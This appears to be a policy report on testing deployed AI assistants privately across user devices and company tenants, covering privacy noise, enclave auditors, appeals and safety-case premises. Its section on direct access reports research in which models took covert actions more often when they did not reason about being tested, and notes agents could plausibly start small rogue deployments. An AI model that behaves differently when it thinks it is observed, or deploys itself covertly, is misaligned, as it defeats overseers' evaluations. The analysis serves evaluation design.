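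A company's tenant runs on servers, so a test there can use 1,000 items instead of 20. Under the chance disagreement assumed earlier, this would cut the standard deviation of D from about 12 points to 1.7. Running on servers also makes long agent tasks practical.

The tenant also has an administrator who controls what runs there. The administrator can refuse the test, or alter it without meaning to cheat, for example by tightening the test account's permissions the day before. The company also has commercial reasons to refuse, because an answer to a chemistry item may quote a formula the company has never disclosed.

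### The test tools companies already have

Companies can already test their agents privately. Microsoft's *Run tests and view results* explains how to do this in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The software signs in with a connected user account, sends the agent each question in a test set and marks each answer pass or fail. The agent's builders can see the pass rate, the transcripts and the files and tools that the agent used. They can also compare two runs of the same test set to see which cases changed from fail to pass or the reverse. A company could get something close to D by running the set once with its files and skills attached and once without.

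The documentation describes Microsoft receiving only one kind of test information, optional feedback on how well the grading worked. Staff at the company running the tests see much more. Microsoft warns that results can include sensitive information from the connected account, which every agent builder with access to the results can read. An administrator can switch off one connector to block any test that signs in as a user.

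Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that runs models from several developers, brings in another party, the cloud provider AWS. According to AWS's *Data management and encryption in Amazon Bedrock evaluation job*, AWS copies the customer's data into its own storage during a test, encrypts the copy and deletes it afterwards. The customer can supply the encryption key. AWS then saves the scores, prompts and full answers to storage that the customer has chosen, according to its *Understand how the results of your model evaluation job are saved*. Model developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models.

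These tools let the paint manufacturer learn a lot about its assistant, but the developer and the assessor learn nothing unless the manufacturer tells them.

Providers see more of live use than of tests. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026, customers who wanted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. By November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a different arrangement for that model, in which AWS keeps the traffic, its own staff may review flagged items, and the model developer gets no copy.

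In April 2026, AWS told customers that it might run its harm classifiers on models they had fine-tuned and might share classifier metrics with model developers, which would be similar to an aggregate report. The November version for its European cloud no longer mentions sharing metrics. Like the live comparisons of users with memory on and off, such metrics would not measure capability.

### The noise on 30 results

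Suppose the developer gets a score from all 30 tenants and publishes the share above a threshold, with ε = 1 protecting each whole tenant. The noise on the count has a standard deviation of 1.4, as it did for phones, so the noise on the share is

√2 / 30 = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

With 30 tenants, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points. If three tenants (10%) are above the threshold, then 19 times out of 20 the published share will fall between 0% and 20%. Publishing four reports a year under the same total ε would raise the noise in each report to 19 points. If the companies don't trust a common server and each randomizes its own answer, even a single report has noise of 17.5 points.

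The average D is just as noisy. With each D limited to between −100 and 100, the noise on the average of 30 tenants is 141 / 30, or 4.7 points. Limiting D to between −20 and 20 would cut the noise to about 0.9 points, but a tenant whose D was 60 would then count as 20.

For phones, privacy noise added little to the sampling error. Here the developer has tested every tenant, so there is no sampling error, and it had enough computing power to measure each tenant's D fairly precisely. Privacy noise is therefore the largest error in the published figure, apart from any bias in the judge. Reducing that noise to one point would take about 140 tenants.

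### Protecting an employee or a company

Counting staff instead of companies seems to solve the problem. If each of the 30 tenants has 2,000 employees and the test runs once under each account, the developer has 60,000 results. Noise that hides one employee's result has a standard deviation of

√2 / 60,000 = 0.000024, or 0.0024 points

That would not hide the paint manufacturer. If a shared skill pushes all its accounts over the threshold together, the count rises by 2,000, and noise of 1.4 cannot disguise this. To protect the company, the noise has to cover all 2,000 accounts:

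√2 × 2,000 / 60,000 = 0.047, or 4.7 points

The extra accounts have gained nothing, and they may not protect an individual employee either. One chemist who saves a skill for everyone can change 2,000 results, so hiding that chemist's contribution also takes noise of 4.7 points. The smaller noise figure applies only to state that stays personal, such as the Copilot memories in each user's mailbox.

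Adding noise to the report sent to the developer also doesn't protect employees' privacy from their employer, who can read the transcripts. To protect it, the company would have to limit who can see the test results inside the tenant.

The unit to protect depends on what is being tested. Tests of personal memories should protect the individual employee. Shared skills and fine-tuned weights contain the company's secrets, and a company can negotiate over them in a way that Marta can't. With only 30 customers, a contract that limits who sees each result may well be better than adding noise that makes the report useless.

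### Minimum group sizes and how they fail

A simpler protection is a minimum number of tenants behind each published figure, like the minimum that Google plans to add for devices. Companies find this easy to understand, and it adds no noise. It can fail in several ways:

- The group is large but the count is small. A figure based on 30 tenants passes any reasonable minimum, yet it may show that exactly one is above the threshold. Applying the minimum to the count itself would hide the ones and twos that the assessor is looking for.
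- The gap gives the number away. If a histogram of 30 tenants hides one band and the other bands add up to 29, the hidden band contains one tenant.
- Two reports reveal a difference. Suppose the mean D is 4 for 30 tenants, then 1 for 29 after a customer leaves, and the others haven't changed. The customer's D was 30 × 4 − 29 × 1 = 91.
- Members of the group know their own results. In a group of three, two companies that compare notes can work out the third.

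Repeated yes-or-no questions cause a similar leak, as Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, explains. In this design, a language model in an enclave reads a private collection of files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An outsider could still ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron therefore limits the number of questions. Forty questions with four possible answers reveal at most

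40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits

per session. That is too little for a 256-bit key, although four sessions could be enough if each one starts a new allowance. It is more than enough for ordinary business facts. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pin down a price anywhere between 1 and 1,000,000.

### Auditor in a box

A limit on what comes out is also central to *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 proposal for letting two parties that distrust each other check something with a language model. The model has open weights, so both can examine it, and it runs in an enclave. A companion abstract, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, applies the idea to safety monitoring by AI developers. For the paint manufacturer and a developer, it would work like this:

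1. The two sides write a plan that fixes the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and the form of the output. Both sign it, and any change needs new signatures.
2. The enclave publishes a public key together with its attestation. The company's data goes in encrypted with that key.
3. The developer submits a question. A model compares it with the signed scope, and a question outside the scope never runs.
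4. The model answers the question from the data.
5. Ordinary code, which can't be talked into anything, releases the result in the agreed form. This can be a single bit, such as whether D was above 50.

The last step limits the damage if the model misbehaves, since at most one bit can leave in each run. OpenMined, the non-profit behind the software for Google's double-blind pilot, has proposed a similar approval step in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. The auditor writes test code against mock data, and the owner has to approve the code before the auditor can download an answer.

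In a capability test, the easiest use of the box would be to run the judge. One example plan uses an open judge model with 31 billion parameters, more than double the size of the largest small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested. However, the assistant being graded usually runs on a proprietary model elsewhere, so the box would prove that the agreed judge graded the answers but not that the answers came from the assistant the chemists use.

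If the judge is an open model, the company could test wording on its own copy until some passes, as it could with a public guardrail. The proposal suggests that the enclave pick one of several models at random and that each side add a hidden filter to detect attempts to manipulate the model.

### Appealing a wrong flag

The proposal assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong. Rowstron's results suggest how often a verdict can change for no good reason. He had the system judge 21 codebases twice, the second time with the wrong research paper attached. Three of the questions were about the code itself, so the paper should hardly have mattered, but 18 of the 63 answers to them changed.

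In *Auditor in a box*, the flagged party can appeal in two ways. It can make a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typo, and show that the flag disappears. It can also propose a second question whose answer shows that the first was misleading. For example, a name that looked like a reference to a public figure might turn out to be an internal product name. Both appeals run inside the enclave under signed prompts.

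The argument is that a wrong flag always leaves evidence of the error, and the flagged party has every reason to find it. The proposal therefore allows for a more sensitive classifier, since appeals will clear the false alarms. That seems too optimistic for a capability test. If the paint manufacturer's assistant crossed the threshold by luck, there is no typing error to correct. The only remedy is to run the test again, which invites reruns until the assistant is no longer flagged. The proposal's public log of rejected appeals would at least expose those reruns.

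The worked example is much simpler than a capability test. A user uploads her own chat messages, and an AI developer may ask what percentage of the conversations were about work and what percentage were personal. The enclave checks the question, classifies the conversations and releases only the totals, with a minimum group of three. Since there is only one user, the minimum must count conversations. This can hide a single unusual conversation, but the developer still learns the split for that user. A plan for tenants would have to count companies instead, and would then run into the failures described above.

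### Showing that nothing else is going on

The proposal distinguishes positive commitments, which prove that a claimed check is happening, from negative commitments, which prove that nothing else is going on. The enclave provides only positive commitments. It can show that the agreed test ran on the paint manufacturer's main assistant, but it can't rule out that a research group on another floor has a second agent with better skills.

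For the second, the proposal relies on an independent human evaluator, who gets access to an AI developer's data and part of its code. The evaluator decides which questions are worth asking and turns each one into an automatic check that releases perhaps one bit a week, then returns periodically to confirm that the checks are still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. As a precedent, a member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked as an embedded tester at Anthropic.

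Visits may be feasible for a handful of AI developers, but 30 tenants would require 30 sets of visits, and the visitors would see the formulas that the enclave was supposed to keep from outsiders. A company could ask its existing security auditors to do this part, since they already see its systems under confidentiality agreements, but they may be less independent because the company pays them.

The software runs example plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but it is a prototype, and its creators list what is missing:

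- The interface isn't ready for real users.
- The demonstration protects nobody's data, since anyone can sign in as both parties and see what each has submitted.
- Plans and data may disappear if the enclave restarts.
- The tools for agreeing on a plan are only partly built.
- No opponent who really wants to break the guarantees has tried.

### One tenant crosses the threshold

Suppose all 30 companies sign a plan, the enclave tests every tenant, and the assessor receives one bit indicating whether any tenant passed the threshold for dangerous chemistry. The answer is yes because of the paint manufacturer, whose chemists had saved a skill for handling reactive compounds.

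The bit is useful only if it is exact, because with noise at ε = 1 a single tenant would usually go unnoticed, just as a single phone would. But an exact bit also casts suspicion on innocent tenants. If four of the 30 work in chemistry or medicine, the assessor will suspect all four, when only one is responsible.

The three parties want different things:

- The company wants to keep its formulas and its access to the model, and to avoid an accusation that may rest on a judge's mistake.
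- The provider wants to stop misuse without losing customers. In a risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its 30-day retention rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.
- The assessor wants to know whether the danger has gone, which takes some follow-up with the tenant concerned.

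The assessor can't contact the flagged tenant because it doesn't know which of the 30 it is. The provider could restrict all of them, which is reasonable for a mild measure such as blocking one tool for a week, but the other 29 companies would object to anything harsher. If the flagged company knew that the flag was its own, it could restrict the skill to a few licensed chemists. A useful scheme therefore has to send each company its own result, with the answers behind it.

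Live monitoring already leaves much of this work to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system to detect risks across several interactions without OpenAI keeping customer content. Customers investigate the alerts themselves and may hand material over to appeal a decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic requires data retention by default for its strongest models because some misuse shows up only across many requests, according to its *Covered Models*. For customers who can't accept this, Anthropic is introducing a scheme that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Large banks that worked on the scheme wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s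 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Leaving everything to the company is risky because the people who built the capability may be the ones investigating it. AWS has a stronger option on Bedrock because it knows whose account it is. When it detects a possible violation, it can e-mail the account holder for an explanation and suspend access if nobody replies.

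A signed plan could combine the two approaches:

1. The enclave sends each company its own result and tells the assessor how many are above the threshold.
2. A company above the threshold gets 14 days to restrict the skill, or to appeal, and then takes a new test.
3. If it passes the threshold again or misses the deadline, the enclave gives its name to the provider, which can suspend access.
4. The assessor receives the new count.

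If the count falls from one to zero, the assessor knows that the case is closed without learning the name. But a company could also bring the count to zero by moving the skill out of the assistant under test, so someone still has to visit the company.

A fourteen-day wait is hard to defend for a capability that could kill people. For those thresholds, the plan should require that the provider immediately receive the name and enough of the transcript to tell a real result from a grading error. Some companies would refuse to sign such a plan. The provider would know which companies refused, unlike with phone owners who opt out, and could make the test a condition of using its strongest models, as Anthropic did with 30-day retention.

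## What an assessor can conclude from an aggregate report

An assessor who receives an aggregate report, whether it covers 100,000 phones or 30 tenants, eventually has to write a sentence that other people will rely on. A useful one would be:

*On 1 October 2026, fewer than 0.5% of deployed instances exceeded threshold T.*

This is a fleet version of what *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An inability argument claims that the system is safe because its capabilities stay below a set of thresholds. Most of the work in making this argument is justifying the thresholds and showing that the evaluations are valid.

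The assessor has to define the terms first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers developers a checklist of defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine an argument, and one of them is using a key term inconsistently. "Threshold T" is easy to use inconsistently because it could apply either to D, the points that the memories add, or to the total score. An instance that scores 10% without its memories and 60% with them has a D of 50 points. Another that scores 55% and 70% has a D of only 15 points but can do more. The danger depends on the total score, so for this sentence each device should report whether its score with the adapted state exceeds T.

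"Deployed instances" is just as vague until the developer says whether it includes dormant accounts and users who refused testing. If the base model already exceeds T, nearly the whole fleet probably does too, in which case the sentence is false even before testing.

### Seven premises

The sentence follows from the report only if seven things are true:

1. The test used the live state. Where memories are stored in the provider's cloud, software could link the tested snapshot to the one the user's assistant loads, which would be good evidence, though nobody has built such a link for a fleet. Evidence from an agent on the user's own machine is weak, because the owner can swap the files.
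2. The test drew out what the instance can do. Comparing the memory-free run on the device with the developer's best laboratory score exposes a weak set-up. It doesn't show what a determined user could achieve with the same memories, more time and better prompts, so for long tasks this is probably the weakest premise.
3. The grades were right. Answer keys and checking programs are strong evidence. A judge model is moderate evidence at best, since the developer can normally measure its errors only on invented users.
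4. The reporting instances represent the rest. The evidence consists of the share that reported, the device logs and any follow-up sample. Even if 96% report, the missing 4% could break a limit of 0.5% on their own, so the claim always needs some assumption about them.
5. The agreed software produced the numbers. Attestation from a server enclave is strong evidence against mistakes and shortcuts, and weaker evidence against a state or a dishonest chip maker. Most laptops can't provide it.
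6. The noise left the effect visible. This premise has the best support, because anyone can calculate the noise. Central noise at ε = 1 is negligible beside a limit of 500 in 100,000.
7. Nothing important has changed since. Version logs show when the model or its tools changed, but memories change with every conversation, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations as memory grew. A report that is good evidence after a week may be poor evidence after six months, and a major model update could make it worthless.

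Most failures of these premises make the fleet look safer than it is. A snapshot without its memories, a short time limit, drop-out among heavy users and growth since the test would tend to make the reported rate too low. The main exception is a judge that flags harmless answers, which makes the rate too high. An assessor should therefore not treat a reported 0.3% as equally likely to be too high or too low.

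Several premises can also fail for the same reason. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews the defeaters for a safety case and notes that two of the case's claims rest on one proxy-evaluation method instead of independent evaluations. A federated test could have a similar weakness if the developer uses the same invented users to calibrate the judge, set the time limit and choose the correction for missing instances. One wrong assumption about real users would then weaken all three premises.

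### Which claims the report supports

An aggregate report gives weaker support for stronger claims. An assessor can infer a trend only if the report's errors stay constant, and can estimate a rate only if they are small. To show that no dangerous instance exists, the test has to cover the whole fleet, and to rule out untested capabilities it would have to cover everything an instance might do.

An aggregate report best supports conclusions about how the gap between the personalized models and the base model changes over time. Suppose personalization raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of two percentage points in June and five in October. A judge that misses a fifth of harmful answers shrinks both figures in the same proportion, and running both models on each device cancels the differences between devices. The developer still has to check that similar instances reported both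 times. A reported rise is stronger evidence than a report of no change, because a test too weak to draw out the effect would also show no change.

Errors from false flags and drop-out no longer cancel when an assessor estimates a rate across the fleet. False flags can push the reported rate past 0.5% even when no instance is dangerous, and drop-out can make the reported rate several times lower than the true one. The report can support a range for the rate if it states the assumptions about missing instances alongside it.

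The absence of any dangerous instance has very little support. Differential privacy alone can hide a single case, but removing the noise would not be enough. Suppose that eight of 100,000 instances are dangerous and that a perfect test with an exact count reaches a random 30% of the fleet. The chance that it misses all eight is

0.7⁸ = 0.058, or 5.8%

By the usual 95% standard, a count of zero from 30,000 instances therefore can't rule out eight dangerous ones.

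An aggregate report contains scores only on items that somebody chose in advance, so it gives no information about capabilities that nobody thought to test. If many companies' assistants had saved a skill for getting around expense controls, a chemistry test would not show it. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* encourages developers to include at least one threat that nobody discusses in the literature. That is good advice, but it only adds to a fixed list of tests.

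### What direct access adds

A score of zero might mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that a tool crashed. An evaluator with direct access can usually tell which by reading the transcript. A device can count refusals and crashes separately, but it can only count the kinds of failure that somebody anticipated.

The evaluator can also change the prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, says that evaluators looking for a model's upper limit may need to adjust prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals. In a federated test, each adjustment requires another round on users' machines and another published statistic, which uses up some of the privacy allowance.

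Direct access also lets the evaluator investigate unexpected results. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives an example from a project with OpenAI. Apollo had noticed that models sometimes reason about whether they are being tested, so it edited that reasoning in OpenAI's o3. Removing the reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An aggregate report would have given a rate of about 13%, with no sign that the rate depended on whether the model thought it was being tested.

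The same problem, known as evaluation awareness, could affect a federated test, and subtraction wouldn't remove its effect. Marta's assistant has a year of notes about translation, hiking and rent. Twenty chemistry questions in the middle of the night don't fit that history, so the run with memories may look more like a test than the run without them. But her real files are more convincing than most laboratory simulations. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

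A device could count how often the model's visible reasoning mentions a test, but this would probably miss most cases of evaluation awareness. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. The analysis required access to the model's internal activations.

Evaluators ask for much more than a table of statistics. Apollo's minimum is the raw chain of thought, the activations, the ability to fine-tune, versions with fewer safety measures and all relevant tools. It also wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the company's own evaluators had. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, plus non-public information about how they use and monitor AI.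 A count above a threshold could not support METR's conclusion that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort such arrangements into three levels:

- AL1: the evaluator can query the model and read its answers, and receives minimal information about it.
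- AL2: the evaluator also gets limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities of each word, and substantial information.
- AL3: the evaluator gets full access, including activations and fine-tuning, and comprehensive information.

An aggregate report falls below AL1, because the assessor neither queries the instances nor reads their answers. But it can cover models running with 100,000 people's memories, and even AL3 access to the base model reveals nothing about what is in those memories.

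Evaluators also want more time to test models. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A federated test could run for months after release, which partly makes up for its lack of depth.

### What the EU code asks for after release

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the clearest official account of what developers should do once a model is on the market. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Companies that sign it commit to several things after release:

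- They run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they define by measures such as time, user access or the tools a model can use.
- They monitor the model in use, including inside their own products. The code's examples include anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs.
- They give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Models that are similarly safe to an accepted reference model are exempt.
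- They update their report to the EU's AI Office when the model's capabilities, tools or integrations change materially. For their most capable models they update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The code does not mention an assistant's memories of its user. It applies to models, not AI systems, but it asks developers to consider other software that a model may be integrated into, which seems to include memory frameworks. A developer that adds long-term memory to a released model could therefore have to update its report. If so, the code requires the developer to do the new assessment before the change reaches users.

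A federated test could count as one of the lighter evaluations or as part of the monitoring. It could hardly replace the full evaluations that the code requires before release, in which the tester has to try at least as hard as a relevant misuser would. The developer also has to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks, which isn't possible if the test deletes Marta's answers.

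### Planted instances

The assessor can add dangerous instances to the fleet to find out how often the test misses them. This extends the earlier idea of hidden accounts with invented memories. The assessor gives each account a saved skill that lifts the base model above T in the laboratory, then checks whether the federated test detects these instances.

Suppose the assessor plants 200 such instances on machines it controls, and 140 of them report a score above T. The detection rate s is 70%. If the published count for the whole fleet is 170, the number of real instances above T is roughly

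(170 − 140) / 0.7 = 43

With 200 planted instances, the detection rate is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which puts the estimated total of real instances between 39 and 47. The count of 30 detected real instances adds further uncertainty. If the assessor plants only 60 instances and the test finds all of them, the miss rate is probably below 5%.

The planted skills should be harmless, such as a skill for a stand-in task like an unusual but safe synthesis. They should also vary in strength, since a test that detects an instance far above T may miss one just above it. SkillsBench suggests that building them is practical, because its expert-written skills raised pass rates by about 17 points on average. The EU code lists a related method, model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. Nobody appears to have tried planting instances in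 a federated test.

Planting tests several premises at once, because the test will miss planted instances if the time limit is too short, the judge is too lenient or the software is wrong. Under the checklist of defeaters, developers should reconsider their confidence when comparable methods have missed a capability, and planting can show whether their own test misses one. But planting covers only the kinds of skill somebody thought to plant. It also reveals little about drop-out, because the assessor's machines stay plugged in. Knowledge scattered through a year of notes may also be harder to draw out than one well-written skill.

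### Volunteers and invented users

Volunteers who give an assessor full access to their instances can provide transcripts, which the fleet's aggregate reports don't include. The assessor could then read their notes, repeat each run with better prompts and more time, and grade the answers by hand. As a small precedent, 38 people gave researchers two weeks of chat history for the 2025 sycophancy study.

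The most useful result would be a comparison of the two methods on the same people. If the federated test finds two of 100 volunteers above T and the full investigation finds eight, the federated test is missing most cases, and testing more devices would not have revealed that. A sample this small can't support an exact correction, but it would give the assessor reason not to rely on the fleet figure alone. Volunteers' answers would also provide the random samples that the EU code requires, after somebody removed details about clients and relatives who never agreed to take part.

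Evidence from volunteers strengthens the premises about effort and grading but gives almost no support to the one about missing instances, because volunteers are unlikely to resemble the users of most concern and some will delete embarrassing notes beforehand.

Because invented users have no privacy to protect, a developer can test them with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, fine-tune the model and examine its activations. The developer can also replay years of memory growth in a few days. The invented memories must reach the model as real ones do, because pasting them straight into the prompt would skip the software that decides what an assistant remembers. Zhang and colleagues had each memory framework build its own memories from earlier conversations. For OpenClaw, they stored the benchmark's memories as files in the agent's workspace and retrieved them through OpenClaw's own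 search tool.

Laboratory work also shows how a summary statistic can mislead. A report on the May 2026 memory study might well quote only the judge's 91% agreement with human graders, and an assessor who saw only that figure would not know that the judge raised many false alarms about memory.

The fleet can in turn make the laboratory work more realistic. Devices could report, with noise added, how many saved skills they hold, how many of those include scripts and how large their memories are. The developer would then invent test users with the same mix instead of guessing. Anything alarming found in the laboratory would become a new item in the next federated round. This is the only way the federated test can come to cover capabilities that its designers hadn't considered.

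### A rule fixed in advance

Without an agreed rule, a developer that sees a worrying count can dismiss it as noise or a judge's mistake. Such a rule would fit naturally in the EU code's requirement that developers report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for calling a model's risks acceptable would no longer hold.

The count that triggers an investigation should allow for chance. Suppose that, based on memory-free laboratory runs, about ten of 100,000 instances are expected to exceed T by chance, and the published count has noise at ε = 1. If the developer promises to investigate whenever the count exceeds 16, chance and noise will trigger a needless investigation about 5% of the time. If ten instances are truly dangerous and the test detects all of them, the count will trigger an investigation about 88% of the time.

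A complete rule would also cover reports that are unreliable or missing:

- If the test finds fewer than 80% of the planted instances, the round is void, and nobody may present it as clean.
- If the share of instances that report falls below an agreed level, the developer runs a follow-up sample.
- A new model version, tool or memory system requires a new round before release.
- If no report appears by the due date, the investigation starts anyway.

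METR's pilot shows why the last item matters. Companies could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, so a reader can't tell whether another company joined and withdrew. The rule should also specify what happens after a trigger, such as central tests of the skills involved or a message on affected devices asking users to share a transcript.

The developer can publish the rule and the method without publishing the test items. UK AISI summarises a similar argument by Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly but withhold sensitive material such as chemical, biological or cyber datasets. The list of planted accounts also has to stay secret, especially from the developer.

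| Premise | What the additions contribute | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Live state | Volunteers can compare the snapshot with the assistant they use | Owners who keep two sets of files |
| Effort | Planted instances give a detection rate, and work on volunteers and invented users shows what more effort achieves | Abilities unlike the planted ones |
| Grades | People can check the judge on volunteers' real answers | Answers from users unlike the volunteers |
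| Missing instances | The rule sets a minimum share and a follow-up | Users who refuse |
| Agreed software | Planted instances expose a swapped judge or a short time limit | A developer that recognises the planted accounts |
| Noise | Planted instances show how large a group the count can detect | Single cases |
| No change since | The rule forces a new round after updates, and invented users show the effect of growth | Changes that nobody logs |

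### Do such reports offer false comfort?

The case against aggregate reports is based on *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026), which describes failures, such as a gradual loss of safety behaviour, that stay hidden because averages and secure aggregation mask what happens to a few users. The paper also rates twelve benchmarks. The six federated ones mostly measured system performance, the six central ones measured behaviour but needed direct access to the model, and none did both.

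Their paper presents an argument and a literature review, not an experiment, and they acknowledge that the ratings involve subjective judgement. It also concerns models that many users train together, where averaging mixes everyone's changes into one shared model. A federated test leaves each instance unchanged, and a histogram can show a small group that an average would hide. But their central point still applies, because privacy removes the evidence needed to notice an unexpected failure.

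A critic can add that a clean report changes very little. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the fleet has a serious problem. The test gives a clean report 95% of the time when there is no problem, but weak attempts and missing instances mean that it also does so 60% of the time when there is one. After a clean report, the chance of a problem is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.6%

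If the problem is a single dangerous instance and ε = 1, a clean report lowers the 10% only to about 9%. Readers will probably find it far more reassuring than that, because it draws on data from thousands of devices and comes with encryption, signed attestations and figures to two decimal places. Those features show that the process was private and followed the plan, but a careless reader will take them as evidence of safety. The developer also has a reason to prefer a cheap test that seldom finds anything to an outside team that reads transcripts. Over time, the aggregate report could become the excuse for giving evaluators less access.

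Without a federated test, assessors rely on tests of the base model, which can understate the rate of harmful answers from an assistant with memories, as PS-Bench showed. Those tests therefore already give false comfort, and to far more people than an aggregate report would. An aggregate report can at least reflect the memories' effects.

The reply is stronger still when the test raises an alarm. In the same example, the test raises an alarm 40% of the time if there is a problem and 5% of the time if there isn't. An alarm therefore raises the assessor's estimate of the probability of a problem from 10% to 47%, while a clean report lowers it by only three or four points. Oh and Bui want behavioural checks that work under the same privacy limits, rather than an end to federated personalization, and a federated test is an attempt at such a check.

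Better tests also make clean reports more informative. If planted instances showed that the test misses a serious problem only 10% of the time, a clean report would lower the estimated chance of a serious problem from 10% to 1.2%. That would be reassuring, but only about the kinds of problem that were planted.

The reply justifies running these tests, but a developer should not cite a clean result as a reason to give evaluators less access or to remove a safeguard. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the safety case relies heavily on control mechanisms, such as oversight, so many defeaters that would be fatal to an inability argument alone do less damage. An aggregate report is safest to use in a case like this, where filters and limits on tools would still protect people if the report were wrong.
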